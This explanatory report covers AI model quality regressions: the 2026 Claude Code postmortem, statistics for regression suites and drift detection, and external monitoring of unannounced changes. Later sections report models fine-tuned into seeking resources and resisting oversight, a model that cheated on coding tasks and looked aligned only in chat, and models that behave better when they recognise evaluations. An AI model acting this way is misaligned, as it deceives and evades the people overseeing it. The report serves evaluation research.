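A Claude Code session is one long conversation, and the harness sends all of it to the model again at every turn. This includes the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for each edit stay in context. To avoid reprocessing this text, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a cache and delete it after a period of inactivity. If the user returns after that, the servers have to process the whole conversation again, and the user is charged for it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. Someone with 900,000 tokens of context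 who took an hour's break could lose a significant part of their allowance on the next message.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the session's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block.

Claude might decide before lunch to leave an odd-looking function alone because another program depends on it. After lunch, the function would still be in the conversation but the reason would be gone, so Claude might well "tidy" it. A message sent while Claude was using a tool also counted as a new turn, which could remove the reasoning for the current task. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose strange tools. The deletions were meant to save users' allowances, but they also stopped the servers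 from reusing the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some allowances ran out unexpectedly fast.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so ordinary tests, which start a fresh session and run straight to the end, missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One, on message queues, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

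Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code, and reviewers who see too many will start ignoring its warnings.

### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length. Anthropic says this makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more.

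Anthropic did not explain why this made the code worse, but a likely reason is that a model's own words become part of its input. If the model writes that a test fails because of a date format, that note can guide its next edit. A 25-word limit leaves little room for such notes.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and used ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One drop among many tests could be chance, so it helps that it appeared in both models. Anthropic didn't say how many tasks the test contained, and with few tasks, a difference this small could still be chance.

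The instruction caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", as OpenAI suspected its changes to GPT-4o had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude completes 80% of tasks under the old prompt. It still completes 80% if engineers add only the length limit or only a line telling it not to describe its plans, but 77% if they add both. Removing either line from the new prompt would bring the score back to 80%, so ablations on the prompt users receive can find harm that testing each new line separately on the old prompt misses.

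Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It had written the limit for Opus 4.7 but also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so someone who had stayed on an older model to avoid surprises got the change anyway. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that similar wording remained in the prompt after the withdrawal.

### Why it looked like a general decline

The table shows what was affecting two hypothetical users of Opus 4.6, according to the postmortem and the release notes. Neither user ever changes the effort setting. One is on the Max plan and leaves sessions open over a long lunch. The other is on a Team plan and starts a new session for every task.

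| Dates in 2026 | Max user with long breaks | Team user with fresh sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Medium effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort, lost reasoning | Medium effort |
| 7–9 April | Medium effort, lost reasoning | None of the three |
| 10–15 April | Medium effort | None of the three |
| 16–19 April | Medium effort, length limit | Length limit |
| 20–21 April | Medium effort | None of the three |
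| From 22 April | None of the three | None of the three |

On 8 April, the Team user might have said that Claude Code had recovered while the Max user complained that it forgot everything after lunch, and both would have been right. A week later, the Team user would have been complaining again, about a different problem. Anyone who read hundreds of such posts together would have seen users disagreeing about what was wrong and when it had started, as they might if the complaints were mistaken. This helps explain why Anthropic, which had been investigating the reports since early March, had difficulty with them at first.

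### What Anthropic told users

Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in its release note of 4 March, where it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change the setting. Claude Code also showed a dialog about the change and displayed the effort level the first few times a user opened it. Some people still missed the change. In the Hacker News discussion under a post by Cherny (bcherny), one user wrote that they learned about the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day's work.

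Users got no such notice of the other two changes. The 26 March changelog lists dozens of items, including a new way of displaying large token counts, but not the clearing of old reasoning. The 10 April entry leaves out the fix, and the 16 April entries leave out the length limit. Under the definition Abraham and Bucknall use, both changes were silent updates until the postmortem of 23 April.

Anthropic didn't know about the bug, but it could have announced the change that contained it. A short notice that Claude Code now cleared old reasoning after an hour's break would have pointed users to a likely cause when sessions became forgetful.

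*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that company executives first attributed the problems to changes made for speed and in response to feedback about token use, and said the changelog had covered those changes. Some users felt "gaslit". Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to its postmortem. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the postmortem was constructive but had appeared roughly seven weeks after the first issue shipped.

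Many users suspected that Anthropic was trying to save computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and all three changes reduced the amount of text the model had to process or produce. In the postmortem, the company explained them mainly as ways to give users faster responses and make their allowances last longer. Both motives could have played a part, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

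### Would the remedies have worked?

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to continue the ablations, and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. These steps address the length limit. Anthropic also promised a soak period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make Claude Code less capable.

More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code; many had been using a version for testing new features. This should help in general, but it might not have caught the caching bug, which engineers had also missed on the public version. A test that leaves a session idle for an hour, or moves the clock forward, would be a more direct way to catch it. A soak period would help only if somebody measured a relevant behaviour during it, such as how often Claude repeats work in sessions that resume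 after a break.

Anthropic also opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, and reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. The reset gave people back some of the allowance that the bug may have used up, but it didn't fix bad code they had already accepted.

### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic had already published a similar postmortem in September 2025, about the three faults in its serving systems described earlier. The routing fault began on 5 August and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routine change in how the system distributed traffic then raised the share to a peak of 16% on 31 August.

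The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If a fault hits 1% of requests at random, someone who sends 35 requests has about a 30% chance of encountering it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁵). Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected repeatedly and others not at all. Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) said on 9 September that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That is fair as an average over the month, but it does not describe the experience of users who were repeatedly sent to a faulty server.

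The rate of misrouting also depended on where customers got the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A customer on Vertex could test Sonnet 4 thoroughly and honestly report that nothing was wrong.

Sam McAllister, who wrote the postmortem, gives several reasons why detection was slow. Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. An evaluation on a correctly configured server can show that the weights are sound,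 but it can miss a fault on the server that handles a user's request.

### How far to trust complaints

In both 2025 and 2026, users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. In the later postmortem, Anthropic says it was able to identify and fix the faults because people sent feedback through Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples. Even the length-limit problem was found through an investigation prompted by complaints.

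But people complain after most releases, so complaints alone don't establish that anything broke. In April 2024, users were saying that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment quoted by Willison (2024), that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software, and that the company saw nowhere "where drift could happen". In July 2026, Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that Claude had begun to misread his intentions and suspect him of asking about nefarious things. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected Hacker News posts from the two days around the release of Claude Fable 5.1. Some users called the new model a regression and others defended it. None of these complaints is obviously wrong. New models do behave differently, and Clinton's reassurance about the model file doesn't rule out other faults,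 since those of 2025 and 2026 left the model files untouched.

A rough calculation shows how much a surge of complaints should count for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a real fault in 10% of weeks. Complaints surge in 90% of the weeks with a fault and in 30% of the weeks without one, because of new releases, fashion or bad luck. The probability of a fault, given a surge, is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

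A surge in posts saying that Claude has got lazy raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to establish a fault. One example that others can reproduce can be stronger evidence than many such posts. If such an example appears in 50% of weeks with a fault but only 2% of weeks without one, it raises the probability on its own from 10% to about 74%.

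Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed the best-known complaint of spring 2026 on GitHub, with data analysis by Ben Vanik (Agent Hypervisor, *Thinking Depth Regression*, 2026). Vanik's report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from his logs, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same time, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These are good measures because anyone with the logs can count them without deciding whether Claude "feels" worse.

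The report's explanation for the decline is much weaker than its counts. It links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, but Cherny replied that this changed only the display. The fall in reading also began in mid-February, before any of the changes in the postmortem and soon after Opus 4.6 introduced a mode in which the model decides how long to think. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, and his API requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a different model or different work.

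One of the report's more striking figures is doubtful. A script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping too early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script was not yet running. InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms "align closely" with all three of the causes Anthropic identified, but they can't have reflected the length limit, because the data stop on 1 April, before it was introduced.

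Other figures were harder to use. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, combining defects, security problems and completion rates. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Those tests compare two models, so they don't show whether Claude Code got worse in March.

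A usable report gives engineers something to rerun and helps them rule out causes. For the caching bug, it might have read: "I used version 2.1.90 with Opus 4.6 on high effort and left the session idle from 12:00 to 13:30. Afterwards, Claude undid a decision it had explained that morning. This happened in four sessions out of five, but in none of five sessions without a break." The repeated trials make chance less likely, and the comparison suggests that the break was the trigger. Someone who suspected the effort setting could have run the same tasks on high and on medium. In 2026, running them through the API as well would have shown that the fault lay outside the model, though the 2025 faults also affected the API.

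Complaints also come mostly from people who watch the assistant work. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that quality drops are obvious in interactive use, but in automated pipelines "they're silent until 3 tasks downstream". A company that runs Claude Code overnight may discover a fault only when something built on the bad code fails. By then, the provider may have fixed the fault and shipped several more releases.

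## Regression suites and the smallest shift they can detect

Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the 3% drop that broader tests later linked to the 25-word limit in Claude Code. Whether a regression suite detects a loss of that size depends on which prompts it contains, how many there are and how it scores the answers. Anthropic writes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that teams without good tests tend to find problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others.

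### What goes into a suite

The core of a suite is a fixed set of prompts that every version answers. This set becomes less representative as people find new uses for the assistant, and its prompts can leak into the training data. *RADE* therefore recommends testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one that reflects how requests have shifted.

Recent conversations are a good source of fresh prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method OpenAI used on GPT-5.5, in which the new model rewrites replies from earlier conversations. The Decoder reported that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. That figure covers only kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it is little evidence of how well the method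 predicts small shifts. OpenAI still runs targeted tests, and in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) it presents the replays as an addition to them.

Organisations without their own logs can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the rate of bad behaviour on WildChat predicted the rate in its own traffic to within a factor of about 11 in 95% of cases. That accuracy is useful when some faults are thousands of times as common as others, but it is far too coarse to distinguish a real rate of 5% from one of 7%.

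Because an assistant picks tokens at random, engineers learn more from several answers to each prompt than from one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a hypothetical example with 198 questions, where taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further answers help less and less, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

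Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, even though it may take less compute. Most users don't get the model at that setting, and it can exaggerate small differences. For example, a model that gives the right one-word answer 55% of the time would always be right at temperature zero, and a tiny change in its weights could make it always wrong.

Software can check whether a reply is valid JSON or whether code passes its tests, but detecting sycophancy requires reading the reply. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so most teams have another language model judge the replies against written instructions, and have people label a sample to see how often the model is right.

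Engineers also need a separate result for each behaviour. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who see a combined benchmark score move by a few points and do not know why. Mullen and Gunderman prefer tests of whether a specific expected behaviour happens.

### Changes that cancel out

An overall score can stay the same while many of the individual answers change. Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts and the old version answers 800 correctly. The table shows the new version's results on the same prompts.

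| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 |

The old and new versions each get 800 of the 1,000 prompts right, so accuracy is 80% both times. But the new version gets 60 prompts right that the old one got wrong, and 60 wrong that the old one got right. The drift statistic D, introduced earlier as the probability that the two versions' outcomes (right or wrong) differ, is therefore 12%. If the newly right answers are about film trivia and the newly wrong ones are about medication, the update has made the assistant more dangerous without changing its accuracy.

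Some of that 12% is noise. A model that answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time will get one of two tries right and the other wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). D is therefore hard to interpret until engineers have run a null test, which measures D between two samples from the old version. A D of 12% on 1,000 prompts is hard to attribute to chance if the null test gives 7%, but may be only noise if it gives 11%.

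To find out whether accuracy has changed, engineers can compare the number of answers that became right with the number that became wrong, ignoring prompts whose outcome stayed the same. If the new version is neither better nor worse overall, each changed outcome is equally likely to be an improvement or a loss. Suppose 45 answers became right and 75 became wrong, so that accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. If improvements and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This is McNemar's test, one of the standard methods that *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides in its software for comparing models. An engineer who compared only the two percentages, as if they came from separate sets of prompts, could not rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

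### How many answers it takes

Suppose the old version flatters users in 5% of replies and the new one in 7%. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and is willing to raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the two versions answer separate, independent prompts, each needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07, n is about 2,200 for each version. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200, because the gap is squared in the denominator. Many suites have a few hundred prompts.

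Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce these numbers a great deal. A prompt that invites flattery invites it from both versions, and a paired comparison removes this shared difficulty. The number of prompts then depends on how many outcomes change:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference between the rates, 0.02. Suppose 3% of prompts start producing flattery and 1% stop, so D is 4%. The engineer then needs about 780 prompts instead of 2,200. If the two versions' outcomes are unrelated, D is 11.3% and the formula gives 2,200 again, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

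*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Pairing and repeated sampling therefore work best together. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a gap between two typical models has to reach about 11 points to be significant without either technique, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

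Adding paraphrases of existing questions improves precision less than adding new questions. Writing 30 questions in six ways each gives 180 prompts, but a model that fails one wording will often fail the other five. If answers to paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average is three times what it would be for 180 independent questions (1 + 5 × 0.4), so the 180 prompts give about as much information as 60 unrelated ones. Miller found a similar effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the correct standard error was about three times the one that treats every question as independent. Paraphrases are still worth including because they protect against a result that depends on one odd phrasing.

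Testing many behaviours raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Engineers can keep the total risk below 5% by cutting each measure's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but detecting the rise from 5% to 7% then takes about 4,200 independent answers per version instead of 2,200. They can use fewer answers by treating a first alarm as a reason to rerun that one test on new prompts.

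### Deciding whether to block

A provider should fix its rule for blocking a release before it sees the results. The obvious rule, to block if the new version is significantly worse, rewards a provider for testing too little. Suppose each version is tested on a different set of 200 prompts, and flattery rises from 10 replies to 14. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 2.7 percentage points to a rise of about 6.7. The increase isn't significant, so the update passes, although flattery may have more than doubled.

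It is safer to choose the largest acceptable rise in advance and release only if the data rule out anything bigger. With a limit of 3 points, the same result blocks the update until engineers have run more tests. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) applies this reasoning to changes that make models cheaper to run. A cheaper version counts as equivalent to the original only if the whole 90% interval for the difference in quality lies within 0.3 points of zero on the rating scale. To stop small losses from adding up, engineers can compare each new version with a fixed reference version, using the same limit.

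The limit has to vary by behaviour. Most providers could accept a 3-point rise in overlong replies, but not in replies that encourage self-harm. For very rare and serious faults, no practical random sample is large enough, so the suite needs prompts designed to provoke them.

### Kaplan's test of a test suite

Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, went on to treat a small regression suite as a measuring instrument in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). He checked that the suite read near zero when nothing had changed, then tested it on drift of known strength. He used the open models Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it replies, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which always answers directly.

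The suite has three batteries, or groups of questions. One tests self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. Another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. These two each have 30 questions in six wordings. The third is 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A larger Llama model sorted the replies into categories. On self-interest, for example, a reply could seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counted as aligned.

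Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight batteries after a preliminary run on seven dispositions. Training on harmful advice lowered the share of aligned answers across all seven by an average of 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and, less certainly, by about 16 on oversight. Picking the largest effects from a first run tends to exaggerate them, so he wrote new questions for the main experiments. On those questions, the equivalent fall on self-interest was 12 points.

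To create drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. He compared each model with the one trained only on correct advice, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

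For the null test, every model answered every prompt twice. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan ran this comparison on 40 combinations of model and settings and found a significant difference in two of them, as expected from a 5% false-alarm rate.

The smallest shift that the suite could detect 80% of the time depended on the model. On the self-interest questions, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer to about 95% of them. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. On the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these thresholds would take four times as many questions. A better judge would barely help, because the judge accounted for only 2–16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons.

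Kaplan reports the largest change that each "no change" result could have missed. When a quarter of the training answers were harmful and Qwen's reasoning was off, its self-interest score fell by 4.7 points. That fall could be chance, but the data were also consistent with a fall of 9.2 points, so reporting only "no significant change" would have been true but quite misleading.

### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

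The table shows how far the share of aligned self-interest answers moved, in percentage points, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

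With its reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With its reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift that grew steadily with the share of harmful answers. Qwen's medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, it gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

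In a separate run at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the self-interest drift in the model's answers from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though the software usually cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence, which seemed to reduce the drift too, but clearly by less.

Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning something harmful and then covering it up. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies. He thinks it more likely that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect. If the lack of reasoning in the training data is the main cause, the effect may be weaker when a provider trains a model with its reasoning on, but nobody has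 tested this directly. The sharp change at 90% comes from one small model. The scores for the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the smallest differences in the reasoning-on column are not meaningful.

Even so, providers have good reason to test every reasoning setting they sell. Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026 to make it faster, and many deployers shorten reasoning to save money. In Qwen's case, a change like that would have exposed drift already in the weights, which would have seemed to users like a sudden decline.

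### Reading the model's internal state

Someone who has a model's weights can also look for drift without relying on its answers. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to personality traits. To find one for sycophancy, engineers average the activations recorded when the model is being sycophantic and those recorded when it isn't, then subtract the second average from the first.

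Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use seven such directions at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model system prompts that encouraged or discouraged it and calculated

$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert} \qquad \Delta s = (\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}) \cdot d$$

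Here h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the average activations with the encouraging and discouraging prompts, and dividing their difference by its length gives d a length of 1. The researchers then ran 115 neutral prompts through each new checkpoint. Δs measures how far the average activations have moved along the trait's direction. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but with only two numbers per list, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a move from (2, 1) to (3, 2) would give Δs = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

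Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings, and flagged any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%. On data from fine-tuning topics not used to train the model, this method missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor that used a single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64. A monitor based on the loss figure that engineers normally watch during training missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

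The monitor's main benefit is that it takes fewer resources to run, since it needs no generated answers and no judge. It gave little advance warning. In 24 training runs that turned dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Engineers could therefore use it to choose which checkpoints to give a full behavioural test.

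It also has to be calibrated for each model. Without adjustment, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model, and after recalibration it still missed 16.4%. It was unreliable on models that were misaligned from the start. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, whereas the drift in GPT-4o, Composer and the goblin-prone models began at least partly in reinforcement learning.

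Kaplan used their code on his own models. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's power-seeking reading moved 71% of the way to its value at 100% harmful answers, although its answers with reasoning on hardly changed. But training on correct advice had moved the same reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned. A large movement is therefore a sign that training has changed the model, but engineers need to compare it with the movement from harmless training to tell whether the change is bad.

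Providers can take these readings on their own models, and anyone can take them on an open model. Customers who use a model through an API can't, and outside evaluators can only if the provider gives them access. Kaplan suggests both groups can recover much of the same information by testing with reasoning switched off, but this works only if the provider offers that setting.

### Gates on the deployer's side

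A provider's suite can't cover every product built on its model. Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers run their own checks before they adopt an update. The deployer first writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements for the product, and then builds a test suite with a separate category for each kind of risk. A compatibility gate compares the results with the contract and holds back the update if any category fails.

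Their example is an assistant that writes code for business systems. Its database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, all of its JSON must have the right format, and none of its code may contain a security violation. If a new version fails, the deployer can rewrite the prompts, change the surrounding software or switch to a fallback, then test again. In the researchers' small trial with Claude models, database and login code stayed fairly stable between versions, while the JSON tasks changed more. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, which could break a program that reads it. An average over all the tasks might have hidden the change in the JSON tasks.

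The thresholds need the same statistical care as a provider's. If the database category has 100 prompts, a version with a true pass rate of 96% will fail the gate 37% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 93% will get through 16% of the time. A requirement of no security violations is also weaker than it looks, because finding none in 100 prompts is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 3%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody has settled how many repeated runs are enough.

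The gate can hold back an update only if the deployer can choose whether to adopt it. When a provider changes a model behind the same name, the new version is already answering customers by the time the deployer tests it, so the gate can only warn the deployer of a shift. That warning is still useful if the deployer tests on a schedule. *AI Assurance* recommends continuous testing for this reason, and treats one good run as weaker evidence than steady scores over several weeks.

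### What a suite can still miss

No suite covers everything an assistant might do. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, and adding prompts to its existing tests would not have helped. In ordinary software, engineers can measure what share of the code their tests have run. Chishti and colleagues point out that natural-language requests have no comparable measure, so nobody can say that a suite covers, say, 80% of an assistant's behaviour.

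The format of the tests also affects what they can detect. Kaplan's batteries use only chat, but Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated how much Kaplan's questions resembled a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. The questions that looked most like tests showed about as much drift as the rest, which suggests that recognition did not distort his results much. But he had trained these models on bad advice, and they had no particular incentive to hide it. He mentions that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of another model because the model appeared to recognise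 the evaluation. Replays of real conversations should be harder to recognise, which is another reason to include them in a suite.

The judge can also make drift look smaller than it is, even if the same judge scores both versions. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel in that case, but this is only partly right. On a sample of known medical answers, his judge caught 77% of the harmful ones and passed all the correct ones. With that judge, a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 20% would show up as a rise from 7.7% to 15.4%.

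If the judge changes between tests, an assistant can appear to drift when it hasn't changed. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers 10% of the time in both March and June, but in between, the judge's provider updates the judge, raising the share of harmful answers it catches from 77% to 95%. The measured rate then rises from 7.7% to 9.5%. Pinning the judge to a fixed version prevents this for as long as that version remains available. Kaplan also recommends keeping every reply, so that when the judge has to change, engineers can rescore the March and June replies with the new one.

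## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

People outside a company usually have only its word that a model is still the one they tested. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), from Stanford and Berkeley, was the best-known early attempt to measure how much models change. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to confirm it.

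### When the right answer is always yes

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so accuracy was just the share of questions the model answered "yes". They tried the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost everything composite. In most cases neither version did the divisions needed to find out, so the versions differed mainly in which answer they guessed.

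Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 random composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Answering "composite" every time would score about the same as GPT-4 did in June.

A model could get the March score without real skill. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so someone who called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%, without doing any division. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, so the model may have been doing more than this, but the score alone doesn't show it.

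GPT-4's behaviour certainly changed between March and June, but this doesn't show that it lost any ability. When prompted to think step by step, it gave replies that averaged 638 characters in March and four in June. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model gets its abilities mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects whether the model uses an ability in response to a particular prompt. The June version also put extra text around its code, so the code didn't run as it stood. Chen and colleagues counted this against it, though the code itself might have been as good as before.

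To show that a model has lost an ability, testers would need to try other ways of asking and find that those fail too. A deployer whose product breaks may not care whether the ability is gone or just needs a different prompt, because prompts that took weeks to refine have stopped working either way.

The 2023 comparison was also easier because OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates, which outsiders often can't rely on. Detecting an unannounced change means asking the same questions repeatedly, and that gets expensive. DailyBench ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, and presents a much cheaper method.

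### What one token can reveal

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a token. A probability of 50% corresponds to a log probability of −0.69, and 1% to −4.61. Some APIs return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position in a reply.

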